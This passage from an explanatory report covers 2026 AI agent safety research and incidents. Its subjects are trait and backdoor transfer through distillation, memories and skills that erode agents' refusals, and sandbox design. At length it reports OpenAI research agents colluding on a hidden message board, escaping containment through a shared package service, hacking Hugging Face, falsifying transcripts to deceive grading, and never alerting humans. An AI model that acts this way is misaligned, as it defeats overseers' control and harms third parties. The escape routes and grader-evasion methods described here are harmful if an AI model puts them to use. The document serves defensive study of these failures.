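The controls show that part of the effect in the plan-only test did not come from the teacher's habit of deleting things. Students trained on short plans learned to commit to one action immediately, and that action was sometimes destructive. When the agents could look around before acting, the controls behaved much more like the original model, but the student of the deletion-prone teacher still destroyed something in about a third of its attempts.

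The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs that differed only in their random choices gave plan-only rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. A more realistic test with real computer commands used a different bad habit, a preference for giving everyone full access to files. The student showed it in two of 26 tasks and the original model in none, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also tried and failed to pass on a habit of deleting only after a trigger phrase. They had at most a few hundred plans to train on, whereas Dubiński and colleagues used at least 90,000 number sequences for their backdoor.

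Distillation raised the chance of an attempt, one factor in the risk product, without adding any tool or permission. The student scored about as well as the original model on general ability tests, so a developer who checked only its performance would have missed the change. It also mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. When instructions forbade destruction, nearly all the students had destruction rates between 0% and 3%, which suggests that clear instructions can contain much of the harm. The main danger is in tasks where nobody thought to prohibit destruction.

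### Why filtering is not enough

Filtering removes what a reader or a program can recognise. It is still worthwhile because it would stop a student model from copying a plan that deletes a file. Dang and colleagues also asked another AI model to look for any hint of destruction in the filtered plans. It flagged one plan in 1,200, and students trained without that plan were no safer on average.

Checking each example separately may miss a pattern in the dataset as a whole. The word filter removed 39% to 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the types of task that remained may have carried information about the habit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed on in larger models where the filter kept most of the data. Dang and colleagues could not establish what carried the habit.

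Other defences examine the whole dataset or the training process. Hu and colleagues built a system that searches for the system prompt that would best explain a dataset. It produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs when given only number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. It sometimes identified the trait even when the student had not acquired it, and changing the training method could then cause the student to acquire it. A dataset that had no effect on one student may therefore still affect another.

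Liu and colleagues limited how far the student could move in the direction of a known trait during training. This reduced malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% in Qwen, with almost no loss of accuracy on the numbers task. But the developer has to know which trait to look for. Kitkana and Arora found that a more general method, which held the student close to its original behaviour early in training, had little effect in the digit experiment, where accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%.

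### How model collapse differs

Subliminal learning is easy to confuse with *model collapse*, in which models lose quality and variety as each generation trains on the output of the last. Rare patterns disappear first, because each model produces slightly fewer of them than it learned from. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that collapse always makes a model worse and builds up over repeated rounds. Subliminal learning can happen in a single round, passes on a trait that somebody gave the teacher, and may leave the student's performance intact. Adding human-written data in each round helps prevent collapse, but there is no similar evidence that doing so stops a trait from passing to the student.

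### Whether safeguards travel with abilities

Some safeguards are separate from the model and can't pass to a student model. They include account limits, approval steps, monitoring and the cyber classifiers that AISI switched off for its test. A developer who distils a well-protected model has to build these again for the student.

Other safeguards are tendencies in the weights, such as refusing to help with a crime. None of these experiments tested directly whether such refusals pass on along with skills, but some of the results are relevant. Dang and colleagues trained a student on plans from a teacher that preferred reversible actions. On tasks that required deletion, the student still chose a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. Caution can therefore pass from teacher to student, though here the student may simply have imitated the reversible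 actions, which the filter left in the data.

Training on another model's output can also weaken a model's existing caution. Before training, Qwen refused to name a favourite politician in roughly 20–25% of answers. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that it refused less often after learning from a teacher model that had a favourite. A student model probably learns its teacher's refusals reliably only when the training data includes them. A developer who asks the teacher only ordinary programming questions will collect many examples of programming skill but hardly any refusals.

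The risks of distillation, which means training one model on another's output, matter most when outsiders do it without the original developer's permission. They don't need the model's weights, since anyone who can use the model can save its answers and train on them. They can choose prompts whose answers demonstrate the skills they want, and they can delete any refusals. The original developer has no control over the tools, permissions or monitoring that the new model will have.

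Outsiders still face some limits, because a service that returns only text reveals less than one that also returns probabilities. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a random mathematical function, then trained students on its answers to unrelated prompts. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of the function, while one trained only on the text learned nothing but the format of the answers. This limit applies to skills that don't show in the text, however, so someone who wants a student that can program can still train it on programs the teacher writes.

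Outsiders usually can't start from the same weights as a closed model, so its hidden traits are less likely to reach a student they train on its output. Such transfer is more likely inside a company. Kitkana and Arora note that developers often start a student from weights derived from its teacher because this improves the result. Starting this way also comes close to meeting the theorem's main condition.

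### Testing a model that only teaches

A company may keep a large model internal and use it only to write training data. The model has no users and few tools, so an assessment of what it could do directly would find little risk. But if it tends to delete files or cheat on tests, a student model trained on its output could pick up the same tendency and have access to thousands of customers' computers. Dang and colleagues therefore recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations, and recording which models a student learned from.

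Testing the teacher alone isn't enough, because a stronger trait in the teacher doesn't always mean a stronger effect on the student. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on invented documents. When the documents expressed the preference in the first person, the teachers' preference became stronger, but the students picked up less of it.

Tests of the student can miss a trait too. The student that named the wolf in half its answers would have seemed almost normal to a tester who left out the system prompt used in training. The student with the French backdoor would have passed any test without a woman's name in its prompts.

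## Agents that share notes, memory and skills

Agents can also learn from each other without any training. If one agent writes down a discovery, another can read the note and use the discovery immediately, with no change to its weights.

### Learning without training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent by four parts that can change over time:

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

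M is the model, mem the memory, T the set of tools and W the workflow, meaning the order of steps in which the system uses the model. After a task, an update rule f takes the transcript τ and some feedback r, such as a user's rating, and produces a new version of the agent:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Distillation changes M, but an agent that learns while it works can leave M as it is and change the other three. The harness adds saved notes and descriptions of new tools to the conversation, so the model receives what the agent has learned as text. Deleting a note removes what the agent learned from it, and is easier than removing a habit from a model's weights. But notes also spread more easily than habits, because any model that can read a note can use it, and hundreds of agents can read the same note within hours.

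Agents pass on what they have learned mainly through four channels, which differ in what they leave behind when a run ends.

| Channel | What an agent leaves | What remains after the run | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Questions and answers for other agents | Whatever the message service stores | Operators, if they know the channel exists |
| Shared files | Data, notes or programs | The file, until somebody deletes it | Anyone with access to the folder, unless the file is encrypted |
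| Long-term memory | Notes or summaries of earlier tasks | The notes, for the agent's later tasks | The user or operator, most easily if the notes are plain text |
| Skill library | Programs or instructions for repeated use | The skill, for every agent that can load it | Developers, who can read the code but can't foresee every use |

Suppose the email assistant that sent a contract to the wrong Ms Chen saves her address in its memory as the client's. In its next run, it will send the client's contract to the wrong person again. If the company's other assistants share that memory, they will make the same mistake. Someone who checks the memory may not notice the error, because the name and address look plausible.

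### How harmless memories make an agent less safe

It is hard to show that memory itself makes an agent less safe, because an agent's work also changes over time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an email agent with memory on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated, but they also accumulated for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

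The researchers therefore kept the questions fixed and varied only the memory. They simulated two offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions. They filled the agent's memory with the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on. At each stage they asked the same 40 questions, without letting the agent save its answers. They also asked the same model every question without memory. They counted a violation only if the model without memory had answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to the agent's memory.

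Violations became more common as memory grew, although nobody had planted anything harmful in it. Memory systems that searched widely through their history reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that kept mainly recent messages stayed between 10% and 20%. Randomizing the order of interactions weakened the trend for some systems but did not remove it, so the main cause was the amount of stored material.

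A typical violation is a reply to one diabetic patient that includes another patient's details. Summaries also introduced errors. In one case, a system read two emails promising severance pay, £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. It stored the amounts as a range for European staff, and the assistant then told a third employee to expect £20,000.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers built a stress test from questions that had already caused at least one memory system to fail. A random set of questions gave lower rates with the same upward trend. An AI model judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

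Even memories unrelated to a task can affect it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work inside a user's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. Each of 20 tests included a note from the agent's earlier work that, if followed uncritically, would lead the agent to expose passwords or access keys. The researchers kept this note the same and added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer interactions.

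Violations rose with the amount of added memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 10% on OpenClaw (only two of 20 tests) and 30% on SecLaw (only six of 20). No agent pointed out the problem. The researchers suggest that a large memory draws attention away from safety instructions, and that many routine entries about configuration make handling credentials seem normal.

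### Learning the wrong lesson from success

Agents often save methods that worked, and this can make them less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a large Qwen model, work through a standard set of software problems three times and record useful strategies. They then gave it harmful programming requests. Adding the strategies to its prompt lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests that produced harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%.

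The strategies came from ordinary software work, so the agent did not learn harmful behavior from harmful examples. The comparison doesn't show whether the strategies' content or the longer prompt weakened the refusals. The OpenClaw results suggest that length alone could have some effect.

Feedback from users can also mislead an agent. The researchers wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of actions and their ratings, then a new request for which the highest-rated action was wrong. In one case, the history showed good ratings for reassuring patients, and the agent advised a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. Several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the highest-rated but harmful action in more than 60% of cases. None of the seven models tested did so without the history.

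This is a form of reward hacking that needs no training. The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the figures show how easily a misleading history can steer a model, but not how often real histories mislead.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own history. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Models that trained on their own output, by contrast, became less safe gradually. The researchers used only ten test questions at each stage, so the exact timing is uncertain. But if one experience can change an agent this much, a test from the previous week may be a poor guide to how it behaves today.

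In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), all seven models tested carried out more harmful browser tasks with stored experience than without it. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), agents with contaminated memories scored much lower on safety than agents with no memory.

Simple remedies help only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate for harmful programming requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a filter that checks retrieved memories before the agent answers. It caught at least 97% of violations, but its scores imply that around half or more of its warnings were false alarms. *MemEvoBench* reports that tools for correcting faulty memories worked considerably better than safety instructions.

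### Skills that outlive their first task

A skill that was safe for the task that produced it can be unsafe when an agent reuses it for another. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent writes a tool that removes names and phone numbers from customer records. It later uses the same tool on medical records, where it leaves in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

To measure the problem, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second involved a security risk. On average across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the checks that the new task required. Reviewing a tool when an agent creates it would catch only the first kind of failure. The researchers therefore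 recommend a second review when an agent reuses the tool, though they did not test this.

Agents were even worse at judging tools made by others. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of them. Telling it to check each project's safety first raised that to 69.0%.

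Changing the workflow can have a similar effect. An automated search for a better coding workflow produced a harmless-looking one that generated three answers and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step tended to choose the most detailed answer.

Most of these experiments involve a single agent learning from its own past. When many agents can write to the same place, each can build on what the others have found, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

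### The first notes

OpenAI's research agents could install software from an internal package service, a store of ready-made programs, without contacting the internet. OpenAI traces the first file an agent wrote there to April 20. On May 8, during training, an agent needed documents from the internet that it couldn't open. It tried to reach them through the package service, failed, and accidentally left a file behind.

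The first deliberate note appeared on May 12, when an agent that lacked a scientific data file left a message asking other agents to upload it if they had it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own. OpenAI had given all of them the same login for the service, so they didn't need to break into anything.

By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, relying partly on information from this improvised message board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access, but the activity continued. On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, the hacking test described earlier, gained administrator control of the package service.

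On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. The staff who responded traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept using the service so heavily that it broke down late on July 4. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and OpenAI shut the service down. It then removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaw it had found and started a rebuilt version. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

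### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The rebuilt service contained none of the old messages, but agents reached the internet through it early on July 8 and had a new message board later that day. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained partly during the weeks when the first board existed, and wiping the service couldn't remove a habit that training had reinforced.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account of the days that followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack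 ran on the internal model. The rest ran on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards against hacking.

On July 9, agents broke into a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, which gave them a better internet connection. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed publicly and posted them on the board. Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential data. By that afternoon, another agent could run its own commands on those servers. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one part of a server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

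Agents eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of its source code. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The attack slowed early on July 12, when many runs ended at once for reasons the METR investigators could not establish. It stopped on July 13, when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents.

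Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On July 19, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about the package service, and staff began to stop the hacking tests. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, ten weeks after the first note.

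The traces that agents left behind also caused a second incident. On July 19, agents that ran on a different internal model and had not taken part in the original attack found secret keys and code from it in the package service and used them to regain administrator control. To clean up, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disable 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Agents in the British test similarly reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online.

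### The causes OpenAI reports

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents that could not solve their tasks kept searching for help until they found other agents, while those that could had little reason to look.

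OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can. Agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board, but they also had more time to search and come across it, so the link doesn't prove that longer reasoning made them more willing to break rules.

Training taught agents that asking each other for help is useful. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they extended this habit to unapproved channels. In rare cases during training, an agent left notes on shared infrastructure for its own use or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not the only agents there and began to exchange information. Rewards then reinforced the behaviour.

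OpenAI reviewed one of the internal model's training runs to see how this developed. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed that rise.

These causes explain why agents looked for each other, but the shared login and package service made it possible. OpenAI also had chances to intervene in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. The agents' behaviour was new, but people at the company had seen it by June 27 at the latest.

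### What sharing added

Sharing increased what each agent could do and made agents more likely to attempt things they might otherwise have avoided. Both are factors in the risk product.

The simplest gain was that agents could use another agent's work after it had stopped. The agent that founded the main board concluded after about seven hours that its task was impossible. When a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the founder sent it a file of findings. The new agent learned from the file which code the founder had already inspected, so it didn't inspect that code again. It went on to coordinate hundreds of other agents. The METR investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it.

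Agents also built on each other's discoveries. During the attack, one agent found the logins and the first weakness, a second reproduced the method and posted it for everyone, and a third used this access to take control of a server. The share of agents on the board involved in the attack rose from about 20% before the second agent confirmed the method to more than 90% soon afterwards. In total, about 700 agents took part.

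Agents could run some experiments only as a group. An agent normally learns nothing about how a test is graded, because its run ends when it submits an answer. On the board, agents that were nearly out of budget agreed to leave behind small programs that would report on the grading after the agents had shut down. One of these reports revealed part of the command that started the grading program. Other agents risked crashing their own runs to test an idea. When some did crash, the rest of the group warned each other not to repeat the experiment.

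The agents developed shared customs within days, which required no change to their weights. One agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent independently had the same idea, and others copied it. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages cryptographically.

The board also affected what agents were willing to do. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote in its chain of thought: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another found a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it reported this to the board, not to a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that actually alerted them.

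On rare occasions, the group held an agent back. One agent with access to an email account wanted to ask a researcher for private data, and first asked the board for permission. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to gain access, and the first agent dropped the plan. However, both agents were using a system that others had broken into.

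### A shared mistake

Much of this effort rested on a mistaken belief about how the test was graded. Each ExploitGym task, like Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises, asks an agent to retrieve a flag, in this case by exploiting one particular weakness. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper that describes the test and believed that the grading program would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

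OpenAI had not set up such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to get past the nonexistent check by deception, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that joined later picked up useful discoveries from the board, along with the false belief that the check existed.

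OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think that information about the grading was the more important motive. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the grading program in 97 and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. The grading program was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%, though Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they did not check the classifications in detail. Keeping solutions off the internet would remove one motive, but agents that want to understand how they are graded would still have a reason to look around.

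It is also unclear how much the group achieved. The agents never found a general way to cheat the grading they imagined. Many of their theories were wrong, including confident predictions about when their environments would next restart. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, received no reply and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several technical milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. But nobody has run the same agents on the same tasks without a board, so there is no control like the memoryless one in the study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues.

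### How much outsiders could check

The best-supported facts are those that several parties observed. Hugging Face recorded the intrusion on its own systems. The METR investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, along with the contents of the main message board. They estimate that this material covers a little over 90% of the board's activity between July 7 and July 13.

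Several of the most important explanations come only from OpenAI. The company set June 26 as the start of the period under investigation, so the METR investigators did not examine how the first board developed in May. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's response, the effectiveness of its safeguards, or how the behaviour arose in training. As a result, no one outside OpenAI has confirmed the finding that unauthorised communication became more serious while its rate stayed flat. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, although OpenAI drew on their findings when writing it.

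The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could not run the internal model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They were unpaid but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about the report, but they stand by its conclusions.

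A more unusual weakness is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to review transcripts that were far too long for people to read. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it played down an agent's plainly deceptive description of a change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

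The records are not entirely reliable either. Agents falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts while trying to deceive the grading program. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler changes, or changes to the message board after agents regained administrator control on July 19.

Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much these limits matter. One argued that the method would fail completely against models that were seriously trying to hide something. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their first data proved insufficient. The additional data makes the account of what happened on the board much stronger, but the method might not have exposed an agent that had set out to mislead human investigators.

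## Sandboxes and limits on network traffic

OpenAI ran its agents in separate containers without a direct internet connection, but hundreds of them exchanged notes and got online through a package service they all shared. How well a sandbox contains an agent depends on its barriers and on every system the agent can still reach.

### Layers of isolation

Isolation can work at the level of the process, the container, the virtual machine or the network boundary.

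NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user, so they can open the user's private files. The operating system can withhold some of those permissions from a single process (a running program). For example, OpenAI's Codex, in its default mode, has the operating system block all outbound connections (Vaughan, 2026). The block applies regardless of the model's output, but a flaw in the operating system could still let an agent past it.

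A *container* gives a group of processes their own files and network settings and hides the rest of the machine from them. Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the machine and every container on it.

A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the simulation. To get further, it must exploit a flaw in the complex software that imitates the hardware. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who found that the model GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape from an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester blamed "too much attack surface", meaning too many features that might contain a flaw. Even running the machine with a display added some attack surface.

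A *network boundary* is a firewall or gateway outside the agent's machine that controls which traffic can pass. It still works when the agent has full control of the machine, as long as the agent can't change the firewall's or gateway's rules. It doesn't protect files inside the boundary, which the agent can still delete.

According to OpenAI's technical report, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on July 9. One then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt. The agent got around the controls by using the package service, which they had to let it reach.

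Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. For two layers,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, if the first has failed)

If a sandbox and a firewall each stop 99 agents out of 100, and their failures are independent, one agent in 10,000 gets through both. But if an agent that controls the sandbox can also rewrite the firewall's rules, it will almost always get through the firewall too, so about one agent in 100 gets through both. Notes shared between agents also weaken the protection, because an agent that reads how another got past the sandbox or firewall no longer has to find the way itself.

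### Blocking by default

An organisation can limit outbound traffic by listing forbidden destinations, or by blocking everything except listed destinations. A destination left off the list by mistake stays reachable under the first approach but is blocked under the second.

Suppose the office worker's company forbids its email assistant to contact three file-sharing sites. The assistant can still contact any site not on the list, including new ones, and might reach a forbidden site through an unlisted one that passes traffic on. In the British test, an agent got around some restrictions on GitHub by using Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The company may not learn that it left a site off the list until after a leak. If it instead blocks everything except its own mail server, a task fails when the assistant needs another site. The worker will probably complain, and someone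 can decide whether to allow the site.

A sandbox that blocks network traffic by default still lets an agent do whatever an approved destination allows. An agent allowed to contact GitHub to read documentation may also be able to publish code there. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) makes this point about the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The assistant's permissions specified which booking service it could call, but nothing limited whose reservations it could change. Limiting what an agent can do within a service it can reach requires a control separate from the sandbox.

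Some products don't let developers choose which sites an agent can reach. Willison noted in October 2026 that one set of sandboxes could only switch network access on or off. With such a sandbox, a developer whose agent needs a single website has to give it access to all of them.

### Finding the indirect paths

An environment with no internet connection may still be able to reach a service that has one. Suppose a company runs an agent in a sandbox and has three internal services: a package store, a file store and a build server, which assembles finished software. The table lists where each can send data.

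| System | Can send data to |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Package store, file store |
| Package store | Internet |
| File store | Build server |
| Build server | Package store, internet |

To check whether any path out exists, start with the sandbox and add every system it can send data to. Then add everything those systems can send data to, and continue until nothing new appears. In symbols, if Rₙ is the set of systems within n steps of the sandbox,

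Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {every system that some member of Rₙ can send data to}

Here R₀ contains only the sandbox. R₁ adds the package store and the file store, and R₂ adds the build server and the internet. The sandbox isn't sealed, because R₂ includes the internet.

To find every path, follow each branch separately until it reaches the internet or a dead end, without visiting any system twice:

- Sandbox → package store → internet
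- Sandbox → file store → build server → internet
- Sandbox → file store → build server → package store → internet

A security team can easily miss the longest path. If the team stops the sandbox from contacting the package store and disconnects the build server from the internet, it closes the two shorter paths, but data can still travel from the file store to the build server, then to the package store and on to the internet. Disconnecting both the package store and the build server from the internet closes all three paths.

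The hard part is drawing up the table, which should include connections an agent could misuse as well as those the designers intended. OpenAI's package service was connected to the internet to fetch software, and the designers had not expected agents to use that connection for anything else. The table should also cover basic services that people rarely think of as connections. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) mentions a case from September in which OpenAI paused the training of its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

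Even a complete table describes only how people meant to configure the network. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that a misconfigured firewall let an agent leave its network and scan other systems. Someone therefore needs to check the table by trying to get out of the sandbox.

### Rules adopted in 2026

OpenAI's new design is based on the assumption that any single part may fail. High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two layers of network isolation. One layer belongs to the sandbox and the other to the surrounding computing cluster, so the cluster's controls should still restrict an agent that takes over its sandbox. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised system from changing its own network boundary, because such a change would make both layers fail together.

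OpenAI also bans "direct or transitive" internet access for high-risk work, which covers indirect paths like those in the example. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, and it limits outbound traffic to a small set of approved destinations. It is also building tools that use its own models to test these barriers regularly. In the September case, an agent still found a way out after the company had announced these changes, though it is unclear whether they already covered the system involved.

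Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It had already set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, but that work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

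- The sandbox has no internet access by default. The only outside connection leads to the model's API, the interface through which the harness exchanges text with the model.
- The keys that authorise use of the API stay outside the sandbox, where an agent that takes over the sandbox can't copy them.
- The evaluator verifies the isolation before every evaluation. Such a check could have caught the open connection behind Anthropic's own incidents.
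- The evaluator confirms that each task has a solution.

Before the evaluation starts, the evaluator should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the attempt closely, with the internet connection off and ideally a second sandbox around the first. This tests the sandbox against the model it has to contain, although a failed escape doesn't prove that the sandbox has no weaknesses. An evaluation that needs the internet can still go ahead if Anthropic and the evaluator conclude that they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes outside its scope.

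Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) must now justify internet access for an evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. It wants containment that works whether or not a model tests its boundaries.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, warns organisations against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises them to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. The guidance covers tests of cyber capability, not agents in everyday operation.

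### Whether sandboxing is enough

Many security practitioners think the incidents of 2026 happened because laboratories neglected ordinary precautions. In October, the trade publication CSO Online interviewed half a dozen of them. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post about the interviews, summarises their view that the agents got out through gaps that textbook methods from the 1990s would have closed. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO Online that OpenAI's agents succeeded because of a badly configured barrier rather than because they were "super smart". The practitioners also complained that laboratories treat cybersecurity as a branch of AI safety, a field in which the laboratories consider themselves the experts, and reject advice from people who have built sandboxes for decades.

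This explanation clearly fits the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, where the connection was open. Security companies had also seen such behaviour before. Evan Peña of the startup Armadin told Axios about an agent that tried to break out of its virtual machine during a basic exercise because it reasoned that the flag might be on the underlying system. *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by the security company Escape in Help Net Security, describes tests in which agents escaped from misconfigured containers but never from hardened ones.

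It fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI's agents found several flaws that nobody knew about, and no configuration can remove an unknown flaw. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach quotes experts who concluded that standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models most skilled at hacking. They suggested that tests of these models may need an *air gap*, meaning no network connection to any outside system. Escape's result doesn't settle the matter either, since a more capable agent, or thousands of attempts, might find a flaw that its tests did not.

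The practitioners can rightly answer that the flaws in the package service gave agents a way out only because OpenAI had let them reach the service and let the service reach the internet. If the service had had no connection to the internet, agents that took it over could have used it to leave each other messages, but not to get online. OpenAI also made simpler mistakes. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that when the company rebuilt the service in July, it left unfixed a flaw in the Linux kernel that had been publicly disclosed weeks earlier.

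Green's essay also raises a problem that stronger sandboxes would not solve. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared store, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal agents similarly share email, chat and documents. Green argues that this creates the conditions for a *worm*, an attack that spreads by itself. Planted text would take over one agent, which would then pass the text on to the next. Every sandbox could work as designed while this happened, because each agent would use only channels that its owner had approved. OpenAI's researchers have found that models will pass on such self-copying instructions, but Green knows of no case outside the laboratory.

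In a test where agents work on separate tasks and have no need to communicate, the operator can treat a shared store that they can write to as a gap in the isolation and close it. This approach doesn't work for an email assistant, because its job is to read messages from strangers and answer them.

The practitioners are probably right that stricter isolation would have prevented most of the harm in 2026, since nearly all of it came from tests that could have run with far fewer connections. Green's argument applies mainly to agents in everyday use, where isolation can limit the damage but can't remove the channels that make the agent useful. Isolation also leaves the model's propensity unchanged. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

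A barrier can also fail without anyone noticing. Dan Wallach of the research organisation RAND told CSO Online that the break-in at Hugging Face "went on for days, and nobody noticed". Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind.

### What isolation costs

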